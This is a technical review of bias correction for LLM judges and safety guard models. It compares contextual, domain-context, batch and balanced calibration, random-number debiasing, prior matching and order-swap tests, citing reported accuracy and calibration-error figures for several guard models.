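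They also found a preference that depends on the subject matter. GPT-J had to classify tweets as "hate" or "neutral". It favoured neither label when given random English words, but put 95% of its probability on "hate" when given random words from the tweets. Contextual calibration misses this preference because "N/A" doesn't resemble a tweet.

Their method, domain-context calibration, pools the words of the unlabelled test items and draws as many at random as an average item contains. It does this M = 20 times and averages the label probabilities:

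P̄(y|C) = (1/M) Σ_j P(y | random text_j, C).

The predicted label for an item x is the label y with the largest ratio P(y|x, C) / P̄(y|C), where C is the rest of the prompt.

On three tweet tasks (hate, irony and offensive language), GPT-J had an average macro-F1 of 50.8 with eight examples in the prompt. Macro-F1 is a measure of accuracy that gives each label equal weight. Domain-context calibration raised the score to 64.2, while contextual calibration lowered it to 48.4. With no examples in the prompt, contextual calibration lowered the score from 56.0 to 30.9.

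Random words from hateful tweets still carry content, because a jumble of slurs is some evidence of hate even without grammar. Subtracting the judge's log-odds for these words (about 2.9 for a probability of 0.95) removes the average contribution of the vocabulary as well as the offset, leaving the evidence that makes one tweet worse than a typical tweet in the set. This works well for a roughly balanced test set in which many harmless items look hateful, and Fei and colleagues suggest that such hard examples may explain part of the lean. If most of the items were hateful, the method would subtract evidence that the judge should keep.

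### The average over real items

Both kinds of null input can fail when the judge has to compare two texts. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from QNLI, a task in which the model decides whether a sentence answers a question. The null prompt replaces both the question and the sentence with "N/A". Because identical texts appear to entail each other, the model leans towards "entailment". Calibration then subtracts this lean from the scores on real items, where it is absent.

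Contextual calibration lowered the accuracy of PaLM 2-S, a Google model, from 81.2% to 56.9% on this task. Domain-context calibration lowered it to 65.6%, perhaps because some of the random words happened to be related. Contextual calibration raised the accuracy of the larger PaLM 2-L by five points on the same task, so the problem doesn't affect every model. Many safety rubrics also compare two texts by asking whether a reply complies with a request, and replacing both with "N/A" could cause a similar error in a safety grader.

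Batch calibration avoids artificial inputs, since its reference is the average over M real items:

p̂(y|C) = (1/M) Σ_i p(y | x_i, C)

ŷ = argmax_y [p(y|x, C) − p̂(y|C)].

Zhou and colleagues define p as logits, so the subtraction is equivalent to dividing probabilities. The correction needs no additional calls to the model, compared with one for a single null input and 20 for domain-context calibration. About ten unlabelled items were enough for good performance. These are the average accuracies over 13 tasks, with one example per label in the prompt:

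| Correction | PaLM 2-S | PaLM 2-L |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2% | 75.2% |
| Contextual | 62.4% | 77.8% |
| Domain-context | 65.0% | 76.9% |
| Batch | 74.4% | 81.1% |

In the additive model, the batch average is the offset b plus the mean evidence in the batch. Subtracting this average removes the offset but also recentres the evidence, so an item counts as unsafe if it looks worse than the batch average. The same reply can therefore pass in one batch and fail in another. The method assumes that the labels are fairly balanced, which raises the question, particularly for safety classifiers, of how much harm it does when unsafe items are rare.

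One way to limit the risk is to correct for only part of the average. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) do this in *AnyJev Technical Report*, which describes a system at Nokia that reads decisions from the label probabilities of open models. They divide by the batch average raised to a power α = 0.75, chosen using labelled data. In the worked example, with a reference probability of 0.25 and an item at 0.40, this gives 0.60 instead of 0.67. On a yes/no task of detecting prompt injections (instructions hidden in a text to hijack a model), the correction raised mean accuracy across eight models from 73.3% to 76.2%, but they warn that it lowers accuracy when the label mix is extreme.

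"The average over a batch" can also mean two calculations. Zhang, Yang and colleagues average probabilities, while the formula of Zhou and colleagues averages logits. Suppose a batch contains two items, with log-odds of −6 and +2 for "unsafe". The mean log-odds are −2. The mean probability is 0.44, which corresponds to log-odds of −0.23. An item at −1 becomes +1 ("unsafe") after subtracting the mean log-odds, but −0.77 ("safe") after subtracting the log-odds of the mean probability. The difference is greatest when a judge is very confident about some items, so an evaluator who reports batch calibration should say which average it uses.

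### Results on later models

Contextual calibration was designed for models that had only learned to predict text, and it works less well on today's judges, which are instruction-tuned (trained further to follow instructions). Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, tested ten models of 7 to 40 billion parameters on 279 classification tasks. Contextual calibration substantially increased label bias in the instruction-tuned models. Domain-context calibration often helped when the prompt had few examples, but mostly failed with eight or more.

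Reif and Schwartz suggest that placeholders and random words are too unlike the well-formed inputs these models see in instruction tuning. Their alternative removes one of the prompt's examples at a time, has the model label it using the others, and records the label probabilities. It averages these within each true label, then across labels, and uses the result as the reference. With 8 or 16 examples, this method beat the two null-input methods on accuracy and bias, but accuracy still differed considerably between labels.

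Guo and Yuan (2026) studied an extreme case in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, where a model gives nearly every input the same label. They tested five models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. Two write text from left to right, and three are diffusion models, which fill in masked words over several steps. On safety prompts with the labels "safe" and "unsafe", two of the five models answered "unsafe" at least 97% of the time in every arrangement of four or more examples. Half the prompts were safe, so accuracy was about 50%, which looks like guessing and doesn't show that the models almost always gave the same answer.

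Guo and Yuan compared corrections on 45 collapsed combinations of model and labels across 20 pairs of label words. Contextual calibration repaired 16. Batch calibration restored an even split of labels in all 45, but subtracting the average makes this almost automatic. Accuracy is a better test, and it recovered in 36. In the other nine, the model's scores contained no information about the input once the offset was removed, so no correction could have recovered accuracy. The query sets were balanced, which is the most favourable case for batch calibration.

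### Asking the judge for random numbers

Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, turn the random-number test mentioned earlier into a correction. They ask the judge for a number within the scale's range and penalise the numbers it favours.

They generated 100 wordings of the request, kept the ten that the judge found most predictable, and averaged the probabilities of the permitted numbers. This gives a distribution P_random(y). A judge without favourites would match the uniform distribution U(y), which gives every number the same probability. The correction for each score is

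B(y) = log U(y) − log P_random(y),

and the corrected distribution is softmax(l(y) + λB(y)), where l(y) is the logit of score y and λ sets the strength. On a five-point scale, U(y) is 0.2. If the judge produces a 4 with probability 0.4, then B(4) = log 0.5, and at λ = 1 the correction halves the weight of a 4. If it produces a 1 with probability 0.05, the weight of a 1 quadruples. The final score is the average of the possible scores, weighted by their corrected probabilities.

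Since U(y) is the same for every score, it cancels in the softmax, so the method is contextual calibration with a different null input and an adjustable strength. A weakness is that the formula greatly boosts any number the judge almost never produces at random. With the minimum probability of 10⁻¹² that Asato and colleagues set, the boost can reach a factor of 200 billion at λ = 1 on a five-point scale. The value of λ has to limit this boost, and they chose it using items with human scores.

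The experiment used five open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 14B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B and Prometheus 7B, which its developers trained as a judge. A second version of the method put the task instructions before the request for a random number. This table shows the average rank correlation with human scores over the five models, multiplied by 100:

| Task | No correction | Contextual calibration | Random numbers | Random numbers with task instructions |
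|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness of replies | 13.0 | 15.6 | 14.4 | 13.8 |
| Coherence of summaries | 34.4 | 36.8 | 35.0 | 38.0 |
| Similarity of sentences | 61.9 | 68.1 | 65.0 | 71.5 |
| Relatedness of sentences | 56.3 | 62.8 | 58.1 | 61.7 |

Plain contextual calibration beat the simple random-number method on all four tasks, and it beat the version of that method with task instructions on helpfulness and relatedness. Asato and colleagues conclude that their method outperforms earlier ones, and the version with task instructions does have the higher average on summaries and sentence similarity. But those two leads come almost entirely from one model, Llama. On sentence similarity, Llama's correlation rose from 7 to 47 with the new method and to 32 with contextual calibration. The other four models average 77.6 with the new method and 77.3 with contextual calibration. On summaries, their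 average is 43.0 with either method.

The comparison also favours the new method somewhat, because contextual calibration had no strength setting to tune. Tuning can also make results worse. When Asato and colleagues raised the upper limit on λ from 1 to 10, the average for summaries with task instructions fell from 38.0 to 31.4, worse than with no correction. The best λ on the labelled items was often not the best on the test items.

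The method barely helped when judges scored helpfulness, the task closest to ordinary judging of chat replies. Human raters gave 4 out of 4 more often than any other score, while four of the five judges gave most replies a 3. But the judges did not favour 3 when they produced random numbers, so the correction made a 3 even more likely. Asato and colleagues attribute the failure to the models' limited ability. The failure also suggests that asking for a random number does not reliably measure the preference a judge shows when it has a reply to score. Adding the task instructions changed the favourite numbers considerably, which also suggests this.

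### A balanced calibration set

If an evaluator has even a small number of labelled items, it can correct the main weakness of batch calibration, its dependence on the label mix. Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, use 100 items with equal numbers of each correct answer. They average the log-probability of every answer option over these items and subtract the averages from all the other items. The labels serve only to balance the set. They tested the method on 12 open models and compared it with earlier corrections on two, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Averaging their published results by type of question gives these changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

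| Questions | Contextual | Batch | RBCorr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no (4 datasets) | +5.5 | +7.5 | +8.0 |
| Three options (2 datasets) | +6.5 | +4.7 | +5.9 |
| Four options (4 datasets) | −6.0 | −0.1 | −0.2 |

RBCorr barely differs from batch calibration here. This is expected because the test sets were also balanced, and a batch from a balanced set is roughly balanced even when no labels are used to select it. RBCorr should do better than batch calibration on unbalanced sets, but this comparison did not include any.

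Contextual calibration had the best average accuracy on three-option questions, mostly because it raised the base model's accuracy by 11.7 points in one case. In that case, it removed little of the preference. It reduced the distance between the model's answers and an even split by 0.03, from 0.33, while RBCorr reduced it by 0.22. On four-option questions, contextual calibration lowered the base model's accuracy by between 9.5 and 14 points. Two-label safety verdicts are most similar to the yes/no questions, on which all three corrections usually helped.

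RBCorr improved the base model's accuracy by 7.0 points on average over the ten datasets, compared with 1.7 points for the instruction-tuned version. The instruction-tuned model had a weaker preference to begin with, and it is closer to the models that evaluators use as judges.

An estimate made for one configuration rarely works for another. Bhatt and Ivanova took the averages from one configuration and applied them to a second that differed only in the dataset, the model or the prompt. They counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the accuracy gain and the reduction in bias. About 22% of transfers between datasets succeeded, and about 10% of transfers between models or between prompts. Transfers between models or prompts left accuracy about the same on average.

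### When the interface hides the probabilities

All these corrections need the probability of every label, both for the reference input and for each real item. Open models provide these probabilities, but many commercial services do not. For this reason, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) tested only open judges of up to eight billion parameters in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*. Some services provide a partial list. The commercial interface in *Auditing the Judge* returns log-probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens. If a label is missing from the list, the evaluator knows only that its probability is no higher than that of the twentieth token.

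An evaluator who can't see the judge's probabilities can ask for the verdict many times and count the answers. Bhatt and Ivanova suggest sampling at a high temperature, which makes unlikely answers more common, and note that the result may be less precise. If the true probability of "unsafe" for a null input is 0.25, a hundred samples at temperature 1 estimate it with a standard error of about 0.04, which may be good enough. If the true probability is 0.01, there is a 37% chance that "unsafe" never appears in a hundred samples, and the correction would then divide by zero.

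A higher temperature helps with rare labels because it divides the log-odds by a known number. At temperature 2, a probability of 0.01 becomes 0.09, so "unsafe" should appear about nine times in a hundred samples. The evaluator then doubles the measured log-odds to recover the original value. This also doubles the error, but in this example the estimate is still more precise than one from the same number of samples at temperature 1.

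Correcting individual verdicts takes repeated samples of each item as well as an estimate of the judge's preference, because a single "safe" doesn't show whether the reply scored 0.40, which the correction would flip, or 0.02, which it would not. With 20 samples per item, the standard error can still be as high as 0.11. It may be better to spend the money for repeated sampling on human labels, or to use corrections that need only the verdicts, such as presenting two replies in both orders.

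Even when the probabilities are available, they may not match the judge's verdict. Villuri and colleagues compared the first token with the judge's full written answer in pairwise comparisons. On a benchmark of technical questions, three Qwen3 judges started with something other than a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs, although the prompt asked for a single character. Reading only the probabilities of the permitted labels always produces a label, even if the judge was not about to give one. On 924 pairs where the judge did not start with a verdict, this method chose the first-listed reply in both orders 827 times. The judges' written verdicts depended on the order in 47.5% of these pairs, so much of the preference came from how the researchers read the probabilities.

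A null input could make this problem worse, since a chat model that receives "N/A" may start by pointing out that there is nothing to judge. The labels "unsafe" and "safe" might then have probabilities of 0.001 and 0.003. Rescaling turns these into 0.25 and 0.75, the same values as in the worked example, even though the model was very unlikely to give either label.

*AnyJev* adds up the probabilities of all the permitted labels before rescaling them, and excludes results where the total is low. This check exposed a fault with gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI. The prompt ended too early, so the total was 0.000, but the answers still looked plausible. Evaluators could run the same check on null inputs with no additional compute.

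### When the judge reasons first

Many judges write out their reasoning before the verdict, so the probabilities at the verdict token reflect a decision already stated in the text. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) tested whether the judge gave some probability to an alternative label at that token, and found this measurement uninformative because the required format placed the reasoning first. A label with almost no probability at the verdict might still have been a serious candidate when the reasoning began.

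Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured how much reasoning narrows the judgment distribution. When GPT-4o scored single replies, the average standard deviation of its scores was 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it, on a scale from 0 to 1. When it chose the better of two replies, the figures were 0.065 and 0.002.

Null-input calibration is unreliable with such extreme probabilities. Suppose the judge reasons that an empty reply contains nothing harmful and gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.001, then finds a real reply harmless and gives "unsafe" 0.002. Dividing by the null input's probabilities and renormalizing raises the 0.002 to 0.67, so a meaningless difference changes the verdict to "unsafe". The judge's preference may also have influenced its reasoning, which a correction at the last token can't change.

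The simplest solution is to ask for the verdict without reasoning. This may reduce accuracy only slightly when the judge scores replies. Wang and colleagues used the average of the score distribution as the judge's score and found that judges were more accurate without reasoning in 30 of 40 comparisons. On safety items, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 73.0% to 80.8% when it scored each reply alone, while GPT-4o fell from 90.3% to 89.7%. Small models that directly named the better of two replies were often less accurate without reasoning, and one fell from 75.4% to 33.4%. These models date from 2024, and newer judges may depend more on reasoning, especially under a complicated policy.

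If the judge has to keep its reasoning, the probability of a verdict is the share of complete answers, reasoning included, that end in it. An evaluator can estimate this by sampling several answers per item at a temperature above zero. Batch calibration suits these shares better than a null input, because with batch calibration the judge reasons about real replies. But an item that gets the same verdict in every sample has an estimated probability of 0 or 1, and no finite correction to its log-odds will change that.

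## Null-input calibration of safety classifiers

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) were the first to test null-input calibration directly on guard models, in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. They evaluated nine open guard models from 2023 and 2024 on twelve datasets. Six of the models classify both prompts and replies, and the other three classify only replies. They compared contextual calibration, using a single space as the null input, with batch calibration and temperature scaling.

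### What guard models return for a blank

When the prompt was a single space, the probability of "safe" ranged from 29.4% for NVIDIA's Aegis-Guard-Defensive to 99.5% for the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard. With two labels, the correction flags an item when its probability of "unsafe" is higher than the blank prompt's. Llama Guard 2 gave the blank prompt a 98.9% probability of "safe", so the correction lowers its flagging threshold from 0.5 to 0.011 and raises a 5% probability of "unsafe" to 83%. For Aegis-Guard-Defensive, the correction raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.706.

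These readings depend heavily on the content of the null input. When Liu and colleagues replaced the space with the word "unsafe", the log-odds of "unsafe" rose by 1.4 to 2.9 in all six models that classify prompts. The original Llama Guard's probability of "safe" fell from 75.5% to 18.2%. A null input containing even one suggestive word would therefore set a very different threshold.

Replies are harder, because the guard also sees the prompt. Liu and colleagues took 100 safe and 100 unsafe prompts and gave each one a blank reply. An empty reply helps nobody do anything, so the right verdict is "safe" every time. These are the average probabilities of "safe" for the three Llama Guard models:

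| Guard model | Blank prompt | Safe prompts | Unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 73.1% | 62.1% | 29.0% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 99.2% | 63.0% | 21.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 98.8% | 62.9% | 16.4% |

The models were partly grading the prompt when they should have been grading the reply, so a reply has no single null reading. For Llama Guard 3, a blank prompt gives a threshold of 0.012, while averaging over unsafe prompts gives about 0.84.

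Some newer guards have the same fault. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Lek, Mălan and colleagues paired each of 250 safe replies once with a safe prompt and once with an unsafe one. With the unsafe prompt, the share of replies flagged rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 13 for Llama Guard 4. Some of the rise may be legitimate, since "Yes, that would work" means different things after different questions. But the rise was almost zero for ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which use separate templates for prompts and replies. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test set for Southeast Asian languages and cultures, shows a similar pattern in its best-performing guard. Harmful prompts made that guard more likely to judge the reply harmful, whatever the reply contained, while safe prompts had little effect.

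No single constant can remove this pull, but an evaluator could keep each prompt, blank out only the reply, and use the classifier's output as that item's reference. This would require a second call per item, and Liu and colleagues did not try it. Lek and colleagues applied no null-input correction to the newer guards, so the evidence on the correction still comes from the 2024 experiment.

### Calibration error before and after

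Liu and colleagues measured the result by expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy. This table gives it in percentage points, averaged over seven prompt datasets and four reply datasets, next to the null readings:

| Guard model | "Safe" for blank prompt | ECE on prompts, before → after | "Safe" for blank prompt and reply | ECE on replies, before → after |
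|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 75.5% | 28.5 → 25.8 | 73.1% | 22.7 → 19.1 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 98.9% | 22.9 → 20.0 | 99.2% | 23.2 → 30.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 90.5% | 16.1 → 15.4 | 98.8% | 24.0 → 30.6 |
| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | 29.4% | 22.7 → 21.7 | 29.4% | 26.1 → 19.0 |
| Aegis-Guard-Permissive | 53.1% | 22.0 → 21.8 | 53.1% | 19.4 → 20.0 |
| WildGuard | 99.5% | 14.4 → 24.1 | 77.7% | 18.8 → 20.8 |
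| HarmBench-Llama | – | – | 98.8% | 28.0 → 38.4 |
| HarmBench-Mistral | – | – | 91.7% | 17.8 → 26.5 |
| MD-Judge | – | – | 89.3% | 11.4 → 33.3 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the correction is especially effective on prompts, where it lowered the error for five of the six guards. But those reductions were small, and WildGuard's error rose by 9.7 points, more than the other five reductions combined. On replies, the correction lowered the error for only two of nine guards, and MD-Judge's error almost tripled.

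Liu and colleagues suggest that replies fared worse because the guard reads several sentences from two speakers, and a blank is a poor substitute for such an exchange. The blank-reply results above support this explanation, as does the failure of null inputs on two-part questions in Zhou and colleagues' experiments.

The choice of datasets seems to matter at least as much. In two of the seven prompt datasets, every item is harmful, so any push towards "unsafe" helps there, whether or not the guard had a preference to correct. WildGuard's error on those two fell from 4.4 and 6.3 points to almost nothing, but on OpenAI's moderation dataset, where 31% of prompts are harmful, it rose from 33.8 to 58.7. The correction pushes Aegis-Guard-Defensive towards "safe" instead, and its error rose on both all-harmful datasets but fell from 30.2 to 15.6 on OpenAI's.

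Without those two datasets, three of the five gains on prompts become small losses. For the six guards that do both tasks, the correction then raises the average error by 1.9 points on prompts and 0.9 on replies, so it no longer appears to work better on prompts. A separate test on jailbreak prompts fits the same pattern, with the error falling for every guard except Aegis-Guard-Defensive, where it rose from 40.4 to 54.5.

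Newer guards are not clearly better calibrated before correction. Lek and colleagues found an average error of 12.7 points for Llama Guard 4 and 13.8 for the largest Qwen3Guard, compared with 9.5 for Llama Guard 3.

### What calibration error leaves out

Even a large drop in ECE would not show that a fixed preference was gone, because ECE ignores the direction of errors. Hu (2026) shows this in *Safety-Flag* with about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks, half of them harmful. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE of the five general-purpose models in the main ranking, at 12.7 points, but it missed 54% of the harmful items and flagged only 10% of the harmless ones. These rates give a criterion (c) of about 0.7, a strong lean towards "safe".

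Computing ECE separately for harmful and harmless items shows which verdict a model favors. OLMo's error was 31.0 points on harmful items and 6.3 on harmless ones. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless items, and its error was 3.0 points on harmful items and 73.0 on harmless ones. Hu also fitted a temperature to each general-purpose model, which cut ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any verdicts.

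Null-input calibration changes verdicts, so a fall in ECE could reflect a better threshold. It could also occur because the shift happens to favor the dataset's more common label, as with WildGuard on the all-harmful prompts. Hit rates and false-alarm rates before and after calibration would distinguish these explanations, but Liu and colleagues report only ECE in their main comparison.

### A blank reply really is safe

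The main objection to the method is that it treats any departure from an even split on the null input as an error. This is reasonable for film reviews, because "N/A" is neither positive nor negative. But the question "Is this blank reply harmful?" has a correct answer, and a guard that returns "safe" with 98.9% probability may be correct. Qin, Wu and colleagues raise the same problem in *LAMPO* (2024) for hate speech and offensive language, where "N/A" naturally belongs with "non-hate" and "non-offensive".

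The correction subtracts both the offset b and e(null), the evidence the blank itself provides. If a guard has no preference (b = 0) but treats a blank as strong evidence of harmlessness (e(null) = −4.5), the correction adds 4.5 to the log-odds of "unsafe" for every real item, which creates a strong preference for "unsafe". With a d′ of 2 and a neutral criterion, the guard catches 84% of harmful items and flags 16% of harmless ones before the correction. Afterward, it catches 99.9% and flags 89%.

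Results on language tasks are similar. Qin and colleagues applied contextual calibration to Google's Flan-T5-XXL, with five examples per label. Macro-F1 fell from 54.5 to 30.7 on hate speech and from 80.6 to 59.8 on offensive language. A model that gives every item the same label scores about 33 on a balanced two-label set, so the hate speech result is about as bad as ignoring the text. Some of the drop may come from a change in how the answers were read, because Qin and colleagues took the uncorrected verdicts from the model's written answers and the corrected ones from label probabilities.

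WildGuard's results also support the objection. It rated a blank prompt "safe" more strongly than any other guard did, yet it reached an F1 score of 92.8% on jailbreak prompts before any correction. If it were nearly as biased towards "safe" on real prompts, it should have missed many more jailbreak prompts. Most of its null reading is probably e(null), which an evaluator should not correct for.

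The objection is much weaker for a guard that labels a blank input *unsafe*. A blank contains no evidence of harm, so Aegis-Guard-Defensive's reading of 29.4% "safe" must come from its offset. If the blank counts as evidence of harmlessness, the offset is larger than the reading suggests, and the correction removes only part of it but can't overshoot. This may be why Aegis-Guard-Defensive is one of only two guards whose error fell on both tasks.

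Null inputs work well for calibration on tasks where they have no correct label. *Mitigating Word Bias in Zero-shot Prompt-based Classifiers* (2023) compares them with prior matching, which shifts the scores until the average prediction fits a chosen mix of labels, and with the best threshold found using labelled data. On ordinary classification tasks such as sentiment, prior matching often came within 1% of the best threshold, and null inputs did only slightly worse. This result is weak evidence about safety grading, where a null input does have a correct label.

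### Batch calibration when harmful items are rare

The average that batch calibration subtracts depends on how many of the items are harmful. For the same guard, with no preference and a d′ of 2, the log-odds of "unsafe" average +2 on harmful replies and −2 on harmless ones, with a standard deviation of 2 in each group. In a batch of 1,000 replies with 10 harmful ones, the average is −1.96. Subtracting it lowers the flagging threshold from a probability of 0.5 to 0.12. On average, the guard then catches 9.8 of the 10 harmful replies, up from 8.4, but flags 487 harmless ones, up from 157.

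The same calculation for other batches gives:

| True share of harmful replies | Threshold after batch calibration | Harmful replies caught | Harmless replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.12 | 98% | 49% |
| 10% | 0.17 | 96% | 42% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 84% | 16% |
| 90% | 0.83 | 58% | 4% |

The method pushes the guard towards flagging about half of any batch, which is right only when about half the batch is harmful.

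The results of Liu and colleagues follow this pattern closely. On SafeRLHF, where exactly half the replies are harmful, batch calibration did not raise the error of any of the nine guards. On SimpleSafetyTests, where all 100 prompts are harmful, it raised the error of all six guards, by between 4 and 33 points. On replies from WildGuardMix, of which about 17% are harmful, MD-Judge's error rose from 7.7 to 22.9. Liu and colleagues suspected that the varying mix of labels was the cause.

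Researchers working on these methods acknowledge the problem. *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* (2023), which presents a related correction, names the assumption of equally common labels as its main limitation. Guo and Yuan treat batch calibration as a way to locate bias rather than a fix to deploy, partly because it needs the whole test batch.

### Choosing a different target

Prior matching can aim for the true share of harmful items instead of an even split. For the guard above and a share of 1%, it adds −4.6 to every log-odds, which raises the threshold to 0.99. The guard then flags 0.05% of harmless replies but catches only 10% of harmful ones.

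That threshold minimises the number of errors, which is the wrong goal when a miss costs more than a false alarm. Hu scores graders by the cost

R = (1 − π) × FA + π × λ × Miss,

where π is the prevalence, FA the false-alarm rate, Miss the share of harmful items missed, and λ the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm. For a guard whose log-odds are accurate, the best threshold drops by ln λ in log-odds. With λ = 10, this guard's threshold falls to 0.91, and it catches 44% of harmful replies while flagging 1.6% of harmless ones. Hu found that the best choice of model also depends on these two numbers: OLMo, with all its misses, had the lowest cost when at most 5% of content was harmful and misses were not weighted heavily.

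A worse problem is that the evaluator needs to know the prevalence of harmful replies in advance. When the evaluation is meant to measure attack success rate, that prevalence is the result it is trying to find. If the evaluator sets a target of 20%, the guard's average probability of "unsafe" will be 20% whatever the replies contain. Prior matching makes more sense for live traffic, where a separate audit can provide the prevalence, though Lek and colleagues point out that the true ratio is often unknown there too.

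Some methods estimate the label mix instead of assuming it. *OTTER* (2024) adapts classifiers to a given label distribution, which it estimates using black box shift estimation, a technique that combines labelled examples from one source with unlabelled examples from the target. *Beyond Prompting* (2022) groups texts without labels, using their embeddings (numerical representations of meaning), and lets the size of each group adapt to the data. On film reviews with unequal numbers of positive and negative items, this worked much better than K-means, a simpler clustering method that failed completely. Harmful and harmless replies may not form such distinct groups, since a refusal and a compliant answer often discuss the same subject.

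### Setting the threshold with labels

An evaluator with a labelled sample can choose the threshold directly. Zhou and colleagues use a partial correction similar to the one described earlier. They subtract γ times the batch average and pick the γ that works best on labelled items. Average accuracy over 13 tasks rose from 74.3% to 75.3%. For a binary safety verdict, this method sets the threshold indirectly, and changing γ has no effect on the threshold if the batch average is zero.

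Bhatt and Ivanova avoid the prevalence problem by calibrating on equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. The example guard's log-odds average zero over such a set, so their method correctly leaves the guard unchanged, however rare harm is in the batch. The evaluator still has to decide how far to move the threshold to account for prevalence and how serious each kind of error is.

Lek and colleagues take a different route and change what the guard computes. Their model, LLaDA-Guard, doesn't predict a label from the text. It estimates how probable the text would be under each label and takes the difference:

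s = log p(reply | prompt, unsafe) − log p(reply | prompt, safe).

By Bayes' rule, this score measures the evidence from the reply and excludes the prior odds of the two labels, so in principle it removes any general lean towards one label. In practice the model only approximates these probabilities, and its estimates could still favour one label. With the same weights, the score gave an average F1 about four points higher than reading the verdict token directly, and unsafe prompts raised the rate at which it flagged safe replies by only 6 points. The default threshold of s = 0 still assumes that half the items are harmful.

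*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) studies probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. If developers update the model but keep a probe's threshold fixed, the false-positive rate can miss its target. The paper counts a guardrail as damaged if this rate at least doubles or falls by at least half. Evaluators should therefore recheck the threshold on labelled items after every update.

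Calibration may have little to adjust in guards that reason before answering. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares such a guard with one that returns only a label. In the reasoning guard, 99.8% of the verdict probabilities were at zero or one, so moving its threshold from 0.5 to 0.011 would change almost no verdicts. Held to a 1% false-positive rate, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall.

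## Position preferences and correction by reordering

A judge's verdict on two replies can depend partly on which one appears first in the prompt. An evaluator can measure this preference by showing the judge the same two replies in the opposite order, without needing blank inputs, label probabilities or human labels. Since only the order differs, any change in the verdict beyond random variation comes from the order.

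### Slots and names

Most pairwise prompts print one reply labelled "A" and the other below it labelled "B", so a judge that keeps choosing A may favour either the first position or the letter. *CalibraEval* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes these preferences and sets out the four possible combinations of order and labelling.

In the additive model, let q be the evidence that reply x is better than reply y, s the preference for the first slot, and n the preference for the name "A". The log-odds of choosing x are then:

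| Printed first | Printed second | Log-odds of choosing x | With q = 0.5, s = 0.8, n = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x as "A" | y as "B" | q + s + n | 1.6 |
| y as "B" | x as "A" | q − s + n | 0.0 |
| x as "B" | y as "A" | q + s − n | 1.0 |
| y as "A" | x as "B" | q − s − n | −0.6 |

Moving x to the second slot while keeping its name lowers the log-odds from 1.6 to 0.0. Half of that drop, 0.8, is the slot preference. Renaming x while keeping it in the same slot lowers the log-odds from 1.6 to 1.0, and half of that drop, 0.3, is the name preference.

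The usual swap test always prints A above B and exchanges the two texts, which changes the log-odds for a given text from 1.6 to −0.6. Averaging the two values cancels the position and label preferences and leaves 0.5, the true evidence. But the test can't measure each preference separately, because half the difference between the values (1.1) is the sum of the two preferences.

*Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) found that on multiple-choice questions, the option letters (such as A or B) affected models' answers more than the options' positions did, and that the effect of position varied with the model and the task. It's less clear which matters more in judging. Most studies of judges swap the two responses but leave the labels in place, so each response changes both its label and its position, and the position preferences they report combine both effects.

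### What two orders reveal

If the judge is free to declare a tie, judging a pair in both orders can produce four patterns. The same reply can win twice (a stable choice), the same slot can win twice, the judge can choose a winner in one order and declare a tie in the other, or it can tie in both. Usami and colleagues relate these by

choice rate = stable + same-slot + ½ × one-sided,

where the choice rate is the share of individual verdicts that name a winner and the other terms are shares of pairs. One-sided pairs count half because only one of their two verdicts names a winner.

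Three judges compared 60 pairs of answers that were worded differently but met the same checklist requirements, so the correct verdict was always a tie.

| Judge | Same reply twice | Same slot twice | Choice in one order, tie in the other | Tie twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 58 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27 | 32 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 | 5 | 21 | 34 |

Llama and the 14B Qwen model score almost equally badly on choice rate (100% and 99%), but they chose in different ways. Llama almost always chose by position, while Qwen preferred the same text in both orders on 27 pairs. Those stable choices could reflect a preference for some surface feature or a real difference in quality that the checklist missed. Reordering doesn't remove them in either case.

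Usami and colleagues also tested judges on pairs of identical replies. They used 102 new items from RewardBench 2, 17 from each of six categories, including safety. Two Qwen judges, each tested with an ordinary and a strict prompt, chose a winner in 0 of 102 pairs in each of the four conditions. The upper 95% confidence bound on the true rate of such false choices is 2.9%. On the same items, gpt-oss-120b with the ordinary prompt chose a winner twice.

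Declaring ties on identical pairs is weak evidence that a judge has no position preference, because the judge may simply recognize that the two texts are the same. Llama-3.1-8B correctly declared a tie on all 40 identical pairs that contained text, but chose by position on 58 of the 60 pairs with different wording. It also chose a winner on all 80 pairs of blank replies, another case where results on blank inputs are a misleading guide to ordinary judging.

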